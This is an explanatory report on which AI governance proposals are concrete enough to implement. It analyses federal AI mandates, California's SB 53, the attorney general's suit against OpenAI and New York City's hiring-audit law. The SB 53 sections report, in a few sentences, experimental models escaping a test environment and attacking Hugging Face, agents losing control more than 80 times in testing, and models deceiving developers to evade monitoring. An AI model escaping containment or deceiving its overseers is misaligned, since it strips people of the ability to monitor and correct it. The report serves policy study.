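# Which AI governance proposals are concrete enough to implement: transparency, accountability, corrigibility and capability limits as policy targets

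## Policy aims, and what makes a proposal concrete

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company policies through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is made and used. Over the past decade, governments, companies and research groups have issued many documents on the subject, which tend to list the same desired qualities, such as transparency, accountability and reliability. A policy aim is such a quality stated without any explanation of how to achieve it. A mechanism is a specific duty, power or technical measure meant to achieve the aim. For example, "AI developers should be transparent" is an aim, while a duty on certain companies to publish their test results within 30 days of a release, with a fine for those that don't, would be a mechanism.

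Six aims recur in AI governance proposals. Transparency means that the developers or users of AI disclose information about their systems, tests, risks and incidents. Interpretability, which is easily confused with transparency, is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a given output. A bank could publish everything it knows about a lending model and still be unable to explain why the model rejected one applicant. Accountability means that someone must answer to an outside party for what an AI system does and bear consequences for failures. Reliability is the degree to which a system performs correctly and consistently under the conditions it will meet, which may be harsher than those in testing.

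Corrigibility and capability limits are less familiar and come mostly from research on the risks of very capable AI. A corrigible system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. Corrigibility is a disposition of the system, whereas shutdown capability is the operator's technical ability to stop it. An operator with a working power switch has shutdown capability even over a system that would disable the switch if it could. A capability limit restricts how capable an AI system may become, or the resources used to make it more capable.

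### Where the lists come from

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 88 percent of them published after 2016, and coded the principles in each. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. They coded interpretability under transparency and accountability under responsibility, and had no category for corrigibility or limits on capability.

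The guidelines agree less than these counts suggest. Those that called for transparency differed over what developers should disclose, with proposals including source code, the use of data, the limitations of the system and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. Of the 84 documents, 24 addressed only people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its employees. Another 13 did not specify an audience, so it is hard to see how anyone could break their principles.

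*Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) examines why principles like these seldom turn up in government policy. Its main case is an exception, the 2019 guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The group consulted the public on a draft, tried out its checklist in 50 day-long interviews with companies, and supplied "toolboxes" of methods such as testing and certification. The Commission then used the group's seven requirements as the basis for its first plan for legal duties on high-risk AI. Drawing on this case, Stix advises other drafters to first survey the technology, existing law and public opinion, then involve people from many sectors, and finally provide the means to carry out the principles. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest because it comes from a single success, by a committee whose sponsor could propose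 laws. The advice also concerns how a committee should work, so readers still need a way to tell whether a finished text is concrete.

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists dozens of practical measures, including identity checks on the customers of cloud providers, inspections, licences, third-party audits, moratoria and a treaty capping computing power worldwide. According to the review, researchers had done more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. An entry on such a list names a mechanism and gives a rough idea of how it would work, but "third-party audit", for example, leaves open who audits whom, against which criteria, and what happens to a company that fails.

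### Forty-five federal requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines whether the US federal government carried out its AI policy aims once they had the force of law. It covers three legally binding texts: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The 2020 order contains nine principles for federal AI, including that it be reliable, understandable, transparent and accountable, so most of the familiar aims were already official policy. Lawrence, Cui and Ho split the three texts into 45 separate instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall review". In October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence that the responsible body had carried out each one.

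The paper's abstract gives the share of requirements the researchers could verify as "fewer than 40 percent", and later writers repeat that figure. The count in the body of the paper is lower. Agencies had implemented about 27 percent of the 45 requirements and had missed the deadline on seven, and the researchers could not establish the status of another 26. (The text gives the number implemented as 11, which leaves one requirement unaccounted for; 27 percent would be 12.) Agencies may have done some of the unconfirmed work out of public view. But the researchers resolved ambiguities in the agencies' favour, and several of the requirements were to publish a document, so a missing document meant the agency had not complied.

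The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to post a plan for their approach to AI regulation. About a year and a half after the due date, five of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought were probably covered had done so. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI. Neither the order nor the later guidance listed the agencies that had to post a plan. The researchers asked a member of the committee in charge but got no answer.

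The 2020 order required each agency to publish an inventory of its uses of AI, but 168 of 220 agencies had no public inventory. Nobody had told agencies without AI whether they still had to file, so an outsider could not tell which of the 168 had no AI and which had disobeyed. Deadlines helped only sometimes. Agencies carried out the two executive orders' instructions more often when these had a date and a definite product, but they met none of the four dated requirements in the act of Congress.

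Agencies complied more often in the next round, which Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) examined in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. This round consisted of a 2023 executive order and the White House budget office's 2024 memorandum implementing it. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86 percent) had published a compliance plan or a written statement about their use of AI, compared with 12 percent for the earlier plans. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the two groups of agencies differ, and large agencies have more staff for this work. Still, the new instructions set a deadline and made a named official in each agency responsible for the work. The content of the plans was less impressive. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 reported that they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 specified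 safeguards and oversight for it, and only nine explained how the safeguards worked.

Even a duty that agencies obey may do little for the people it concerns. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and 49 governance documents from 19 states. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never receives a notice cannot enforce the requirement. Similarly, when the federal government replaced the 2024 memorandum in April 2025, it kept the inventories, human oversight and appeal, but dropped both the duty to tell people about the AI and their chance to opt out.

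### How "safe milk" became a rule

Food law has turned an aim into a working mechanism. If a statute only required milk to be safe, dairies would not know what they had to do. US states instead adopt a model code, the Pasteurized Milk Ordinance, as their own law. A plant that sells Grade A milk must heat every particle of it to at least 72 °C for 15 seconds, or to 63 °C for 30 minutes. A recording thermometer charts the temperature for the inspector. A laboratory can also test the milk without relying on the chart. Raw milk contains an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, that withstands slightly more heat than the disease-causing bacteria the process targets. If a carton shows too much active enzyme, either the plant underheated the milk or raw milk got in afterwards, and the state can suspend the plant's permit.

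The heating rule is narrower than its aim. It does nothing about antibiotic residues or bacteria that enter the milk later, so the code needs further rules for both. The rule also needs maintenance. In the 1950s American officials raised the temperature for the 30-minute method by about one degree, after research showed that the organism that causes Q fever could survive the old setting. But a dairy knows what it has to do, and an outsider with a test kit can check whether the dairy did it.

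Six questions show what the milk code specifies, and they can equally be asked of any other text, from a law in force to a draft treaty. The table applies them to the milk code and to the plans that the 2019 executive order required from federal agencies.

| Question | Pasteurised milk | Agency AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Plants that process Grade A milk | Agencies with "regulatory authorities"; no public list |
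| What triggers the duty? | Processing milk for sale | Budget-office guidance, issued in November 2020 |
| What must they do, and by when? | Heat to 72 °C for 15 seconds, before sale | Post a plan on a set template by May 2021 |
| How can an outsider check? | Thermometer chart, enzyme test | Look at the agency's website |
| What follows a breach? | Suspension of the permit | No stated penalty |
| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes | Yes |

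The plans had a template and a deadline, and anyone could check them online. But there was no settled list of which agencies had to file one, and no consequence for those that didn't. These two gaps explain only part of the failure. Lawrence and colleagues point to missing expertise, staff and leadership as well as vague mandates. An agency without people who understand AI will write a poor plan however the requirement is worded.

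Others have drawn up similar tests. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) examine five American proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They call a goal without means "merely an aspiration". They left out the question of when, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of measures. Gaikwad and colleagues start from the affected person and ask who is affected, what harm somebody tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the outcome. Their last two questions make the one about breach more precise, because a fine paid to the state is a very different consequence from a right to have a decision corrected. Neither set has a separate question about technical means. That omission matters much more for AI than for milk, which can be checked with a thermometer. A legislature can order an AI developer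 to measure or guarantee something that no one yet knows how to measure or guarantee.

### Rules and standards

It would be natural to conclude that the more specific text is always the better one. Legal theorists have argued about this for a long time, under the heading of rules versus standards. A rule has its content before anyone acts: heat the milk to 72 °C. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or regulator decides whether what somebody did was good enough: sell only milk that is reasonably safe. (Engineers use the word almost the other way round. A technical standard is a detailed specification, much closer to what lawyers mean by a rule.)

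*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two as a matter of costs. Rules typically take more work to write, because someone has to find the right answer in advance, while standards take more work to use, because each person who wants to comply and each judge must work out what they require. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the law will be applied. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours of expert work to find the right pasteurisation temperature, and that without the rule each dairy would spend 20 hours working out what "reasonably safe" requires. With 1,000 dairies, the standard takes 20,000 hours, so the rule saves 18,000. With 50 dairies, the standard takes only 1,000 hours, which is 1,000 fewer than the rule.

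Kaplow's other main point is that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose meaning emerges only after the event. He also separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule may run to one line or to fifty pages. A short rule will catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, but this comes from crude drafting, and a crudely applied standard has the same defect.

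Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, has few developers and changes quickly. On Kaplow's reasoning, both facts favour standards, at least at the start. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches much the same conclusion. It describes a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and invite box-ticking. One of the paper's examples is a rule that developers must fine-tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. Writing this rule into law would tie safety to one technique in a field where techniques are often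 replaced.

They therefore recommend that policymakers begin mostly with principles and grow more specific over time, but only if regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance and governments urgently build up expertise. They also assume that developers can handle uncertainty about what the law demands, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. They concede that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if those assumptions fail.

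A standard works because somebody has the job, the knowledge and the power to say afterwards what it meant. Most ethics guidelines have no such person, and in 2022 the federal agencies subject to the 45 requirements often lacked the staff to follow instructions that were already fairly plain. "Take reasonable care" may bind a company more tightly than a precise duty that no one checks if a competent regulator and a court enforce it, but it is only an aim if nobody interprets it. A blank under "what must they do" therefore need not be a flaw, provided the text says who will fill it in.

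### Compute, and a threshold worked through

Defining "frontier" AI involves the choice between rules and standards. "The most capable models of their time" describes the target well, but a developer about to start a training run cannot be sure whether the finished model will qualify, since capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. Lawmakers have mostly used a numerical threshold instead. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as Schuett and colleagues report, and the 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26.

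If one specialised chip performs 10^15 operations a second, ten thousand of them perform 10^19. At full speed, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 11.6 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. Real training runs leave much of a chip's capacity unused. At 40 percent of full speed, the same totals would take about 29 and 290 days. A developer can make this calculation before training starts, and an outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can get close to the same answer.

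A compute threshold is convenient but less accurate, because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and capability is only a proxy for risk. The threshold can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently or catch a harmless one that was trained wastefully. Schuett and colleagues therefore describe it as a first filter, after which the developers it catches must assess the risks of their models in detail. A fixed threshold also becomes a worse proxy over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross 10^25, and a model can be well above the threshold without being near the frontier.

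## Transparency: California's disclosure law for frontier AI developers

Transparency was the most common principle in the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues counted, and California has since made it a legal duty for the companies that build the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts in *California's SB 53*, the law is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 while asking for rules grounded in evidence about how AI was developing. Before Newsom signed SB 53, an expert group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

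The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), ties most of its duties to "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A lending model that wrongly rejects a million applicants is therefore outside the act's main focus, however much harm it does.

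### Who has to disclose

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in further training qualifies, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

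The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model as capable as any on the market without having to publish how it manages catastrophic risk. It would still have to publish some basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller company that breaches these duties.

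### The framework: fixed headings, open contents

Large developers must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on their websites and comply with it. This is the legal version of the safety frameworks that several AI companies had already issued voluntarily, which set out the dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond to them. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and how it protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft.

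The act fixes these headings, but each developer decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, which tests reveal it, how large a safety margin to keep and what to do when a model fails. A milk code written this way would require every dairy to post the temperature at which it heats its milk, and would fine a dairy only for failing to reach the temperature it posted. An earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final act requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic.

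The duty to comply still makes a difference. Before 2026 a company that abandoned a voluntary commitment faced only criticism. Now a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The ban on misleading statements has an exception for those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer can, however, change its commitments. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, it could loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public about the change four weeks later.

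A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers need only list a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps taken under the framework. They may put all this in the "system card", the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. Any developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

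### What only the state sees

The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others. Internal use doesn't trigger it, even if the company uses the model every day to write software or run experiments. For internal use, a large developer instead sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule", and they are confidential. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, late amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from public disclosure.

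Developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The deadlines are precise, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or bodily injury resulting from theft of or tampering with model weights, or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An event that has not yet harmed anyone counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

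Most near misses therefore go unreported, although they are much of what a regulator would want to learn from. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. If a model escapes its developer's control and might kill someone tomorrow, the escape is not yet a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the act describes.

### The first year

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that the act requires. As Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. Each tier has its own safeguards. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies,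 checked the system cards that OpenAI released afterwards and found no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said that the newer document explains how its existing practices line up with regulatory requirements. This answer works better for cyberattacks, which the older policy covers and for which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, than for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, which OpenAI promises for every model in the newer framework. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the act also requires a public summary of the assessments made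 under the framework and their results.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini of the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. These penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the total would be less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for any of them.

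The first prominent test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That reading of the act's definition is understandable, since public accounts describe a break-in rather than injuries or a billion dollars of damage. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom had vetoed, said that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety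 laws*).

The number of incidents developers reported in 2026 is not yet public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first annual summary until January 2027. That summary will combine the reports and remove the names, so it may show how often incidents occurred but not at which companies.

### The attorney general's suit

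Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, while his office monitored the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, misleading the public about how securely it tested them, and breaking its internal policies.

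These accusations resemble breaches of SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But the complaint's title page lists older, more general statutes. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices by any company. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities stop a public nuisance, which is roughly an activity that endangers or obstructs a whole community. SB 53 could still matter in such a case, because a practice can be "unlawful" under section 17200 if it violates another statute.

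The older laws offer the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. Under SB 53 the attorney general can recover a fine, whereas this suit also seeks an injunction and abatement, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The older laws also don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report such an episode only if it caused the kind of harm the act lists or involved the kind of deception it describes.

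Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, even an attorney general who could legally demand documents had trouble learning what happened inside a company already subject to a transparency law.

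### Disclosure without verification

Critics had warned about this before the act took effect. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the law a good first step for a state but a poor model for the country. Its main objection is that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement has to start from press reports, tips from insiders or the attorney general's own suspicions, and ARI expects it to reach only fairly egregious cases. The brief adds that the act sets no minimum for the commitments themselves. A company could state openly that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and if it found such a risk in a model already on the market, it would have to respond only if its own framework required it to.

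Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reply in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that governments risk entrenching rules that don't work if they regulate early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence, which legislators can then use to write better rules. Public bodies verify the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

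This is a good argument for letting companies write the first version of the rules, but a less convincing account of how California verifies them. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, and the attorney general can sue. But the act does not assign any official to inspect a laboratory, repeat a test or read the unredacted framework. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. The expert report behind the law had concluded, in a passage that ARI quotes, that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". SB 53 adopts the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues recommended, but includes little of the close monitoring that they made a condition of it.

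Disclosure can still help outsiders check whether a developer has done what it promised. The Midas Project, with no special access, compared two public documents and found that a rating OpenAI had promised was missing. It could do this only because the law required OpenAI to write the promise down and keep it. If OpenAI had published all four tiers and rated Astra at the lowest tier for loss of control, the documents would have matched, but outsiders could not have told from them whether the rating was right.

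Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concede much of this, writing that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Their support for the approach is not quite independent, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 expert report and has since moved to Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their list of remaining work is still useful, and much of it concerns details that the act leaves unspecified.

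The act uses a fixed compute threshold to define which companies it covers. Because such a threshold goes out of date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that it is covered and whether outsiders could verify this. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a new act to adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

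It is also unclear how detailed a framework has to be. The penalty section covers failure to publish a "compliant" document, but a company could touch on all ten topics in a few pages of generalities. Nobody is clearly assigned to decide how much detail is enough, so the standard will stay unclear until a court or an official explains it. The law may also encourage vague promises, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "take appropriate measures" than a promise to use exact tests and ratings. OpenAI had trouble over its tiers because it had made a fairly specific promise.

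The Carnegie paper also discusses how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Both companies and members of the public can file reports, and the office must review those from companies but may choose whether to review the others. A narrow definition of an incident may leave the office with too few events to notice a pattern, while a broad one could make serious cases hard to find among minor ones. California could collect near misses separately, with a longer deadline and no suggestion of fault, though this would require amending the law.

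New York considered setting a minimum standard for the companies' safety promises. The RAISE Act, as ARI described it in November 2025 after the legislature had passed it, required developers to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and not to release models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A reasonableness standard is less exact than a 15-day deadline but stricter, since a court could find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had followed its own document. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws. AEI describes these laws and California's as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the Carnegie report calls the two newer laws similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

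### Protection for insiders

The state has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on employees to reveal when a published document is false. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made each report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

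An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can halt the retaliation while the case is pending, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the provisions overall but credits the act with securing a channel for concerns and making companies tell workers their rights.

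The main complaint about the act's whistleblower protections is that few people qualify. The act protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains models and happens to find a hidden test result may not fit that description. Bill digests collected by CalMatters show that earlier versions protected any "employee" and that legislators added the narrower term late. Amendments dated 5 September 2025 in a California Legislature analysis rewrote much of the bill just over three weeks before Newsom signed it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that these changes left many potential whistleblowers exposed to retaliation.

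It is still unclear who asked for the change. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener soon after the bill passed, he said he could not recall the details. The newspaper then requested legislative records. It received letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, but no direct correspondence with Wiener. The letters are consistent with industry pressure but do not establish who was behind the change.

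"Illusion" somewhat overstates the loss. The same late revision also widened the protection by extending the ban on retaliation from large developers to all frontier developers and opening the internal channel to reports of any violation of the act. California's general whistleblower law, which applies in every industry, still protects employees outside the covered group. It protects the engineer, for example, if the engineer reports that the company has violated SB 53.

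LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general whistleblower law protects reports of legal violations but not reports of a serious risk to public safety that breaks no law. Since SB 53 leaves the content of safety policies to the companies, a dangerous practice may well be legal, and only employees covered by SB 53 can safely report it. Contractors are worse off, because the general law covers only employees. AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so some of the people best placed to notice a danger have the least protection.

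### The six questions

SB 53 does well on deadlines and coverage, but the technical means it depends on are only partly in place. Any company can publish a document or send a report within 15 days, but the value of these documents depends on tests and monitoring that remain imperfect. Johnson reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. The act requires developers to describe such methods, whether or not they work.

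| Question | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty and the fines apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What triggers the duty? | Qualifying as a large developer, releasing a new or substantially modified model, or discovering a critical safety incident |
| What must they do, and by when? | Publish and follow a framework they write themselves; report on each model by its release; send internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
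| How can an outsider check? | Compare a company's published documents with each other; no audit or inspection, and incident reports stay confidential |
| What follows a breach? | A fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek |
| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for publishing and reporting; only in part for measuring the risks that the documents describe |

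## Accountability: audits required by law, in hiring and at AI companies

California's attorney general can fine a company that breaks its own safety promises, but SB 53 does not provide for anyone to check whether companies keep them. Audits are the usual way to check. In an independent audit, an outside party examines a system or company against stated criteria. This supports accountability because someone outside the company learns what happened, but the finding achieves little unless someone can act on it. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. In December 2026 a California legislator proposed much more intrusive audits for frontier AI companies.

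### A bias audit for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, such as a program that scores résumés. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, issued detailed rules in 2023. Since 5 July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit of any such tool (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025), and the audit must be no more than a year old when they use the tool.

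Under the rules, the auditor has to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool screens 600 men and 400 women, and selects 180 of the men and 90 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30 percent for men and 22.5 percent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75. The ratio for men is 1 because their selection rate is the highest.

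Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign that a hiring procedure may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the 0.75. A rejected applicant might then cite that figure in a discrimination suit under another law, however.

The auditor must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can show disparities that don't appear in the separate ratios. Suppose each of four groups has 100 applicants, and the tool selects 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 25 percent, and so do white and Black applicants, so the ratios by sex and by race are all 1. But the ratio for both Black women and white men is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

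Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This measure is fairly crude. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20.

The ratio also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so an audit can't reveal that a tool rejects older or disabled applicants. It doesn't measure whether the tool finds suitable people either, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score very well. In a small sample, one applicant can change the ratio considerably. If a tool selects 10 of 50 men and 3 of 20 women, the women's ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

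Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and impact ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess.

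This is about as specific as AI law gets, but it still leaves the auditor and the employer a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as its case study, notes that an employer can leave some historical data out of the audit, such as a particular period, if it discloses the choice. The auditor also decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas, collected audits made under the law while building software to automate them, and list data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the problem areas. Their firm sells a broader kind of bias audit, so they have an interest in finding the legal minimum inadequate, but the arithmetic above supports their criticism.

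### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job applicant's position. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that the law requires employers to disclose. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent). Even where the documents existed, applicants could have trouble finding or using them.

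The researchers couldn't tell whether any of the 373 employers with no audit on their websites had broken the law, because an employer might not use any hiring software, or might use software that it considers to be outside the law. They call this result "null compliance". Lawrence and colleagues had the same difficulty with federal agencies, where a missing inventory could mean that an agency had disobeyed or simply that it had no AI.

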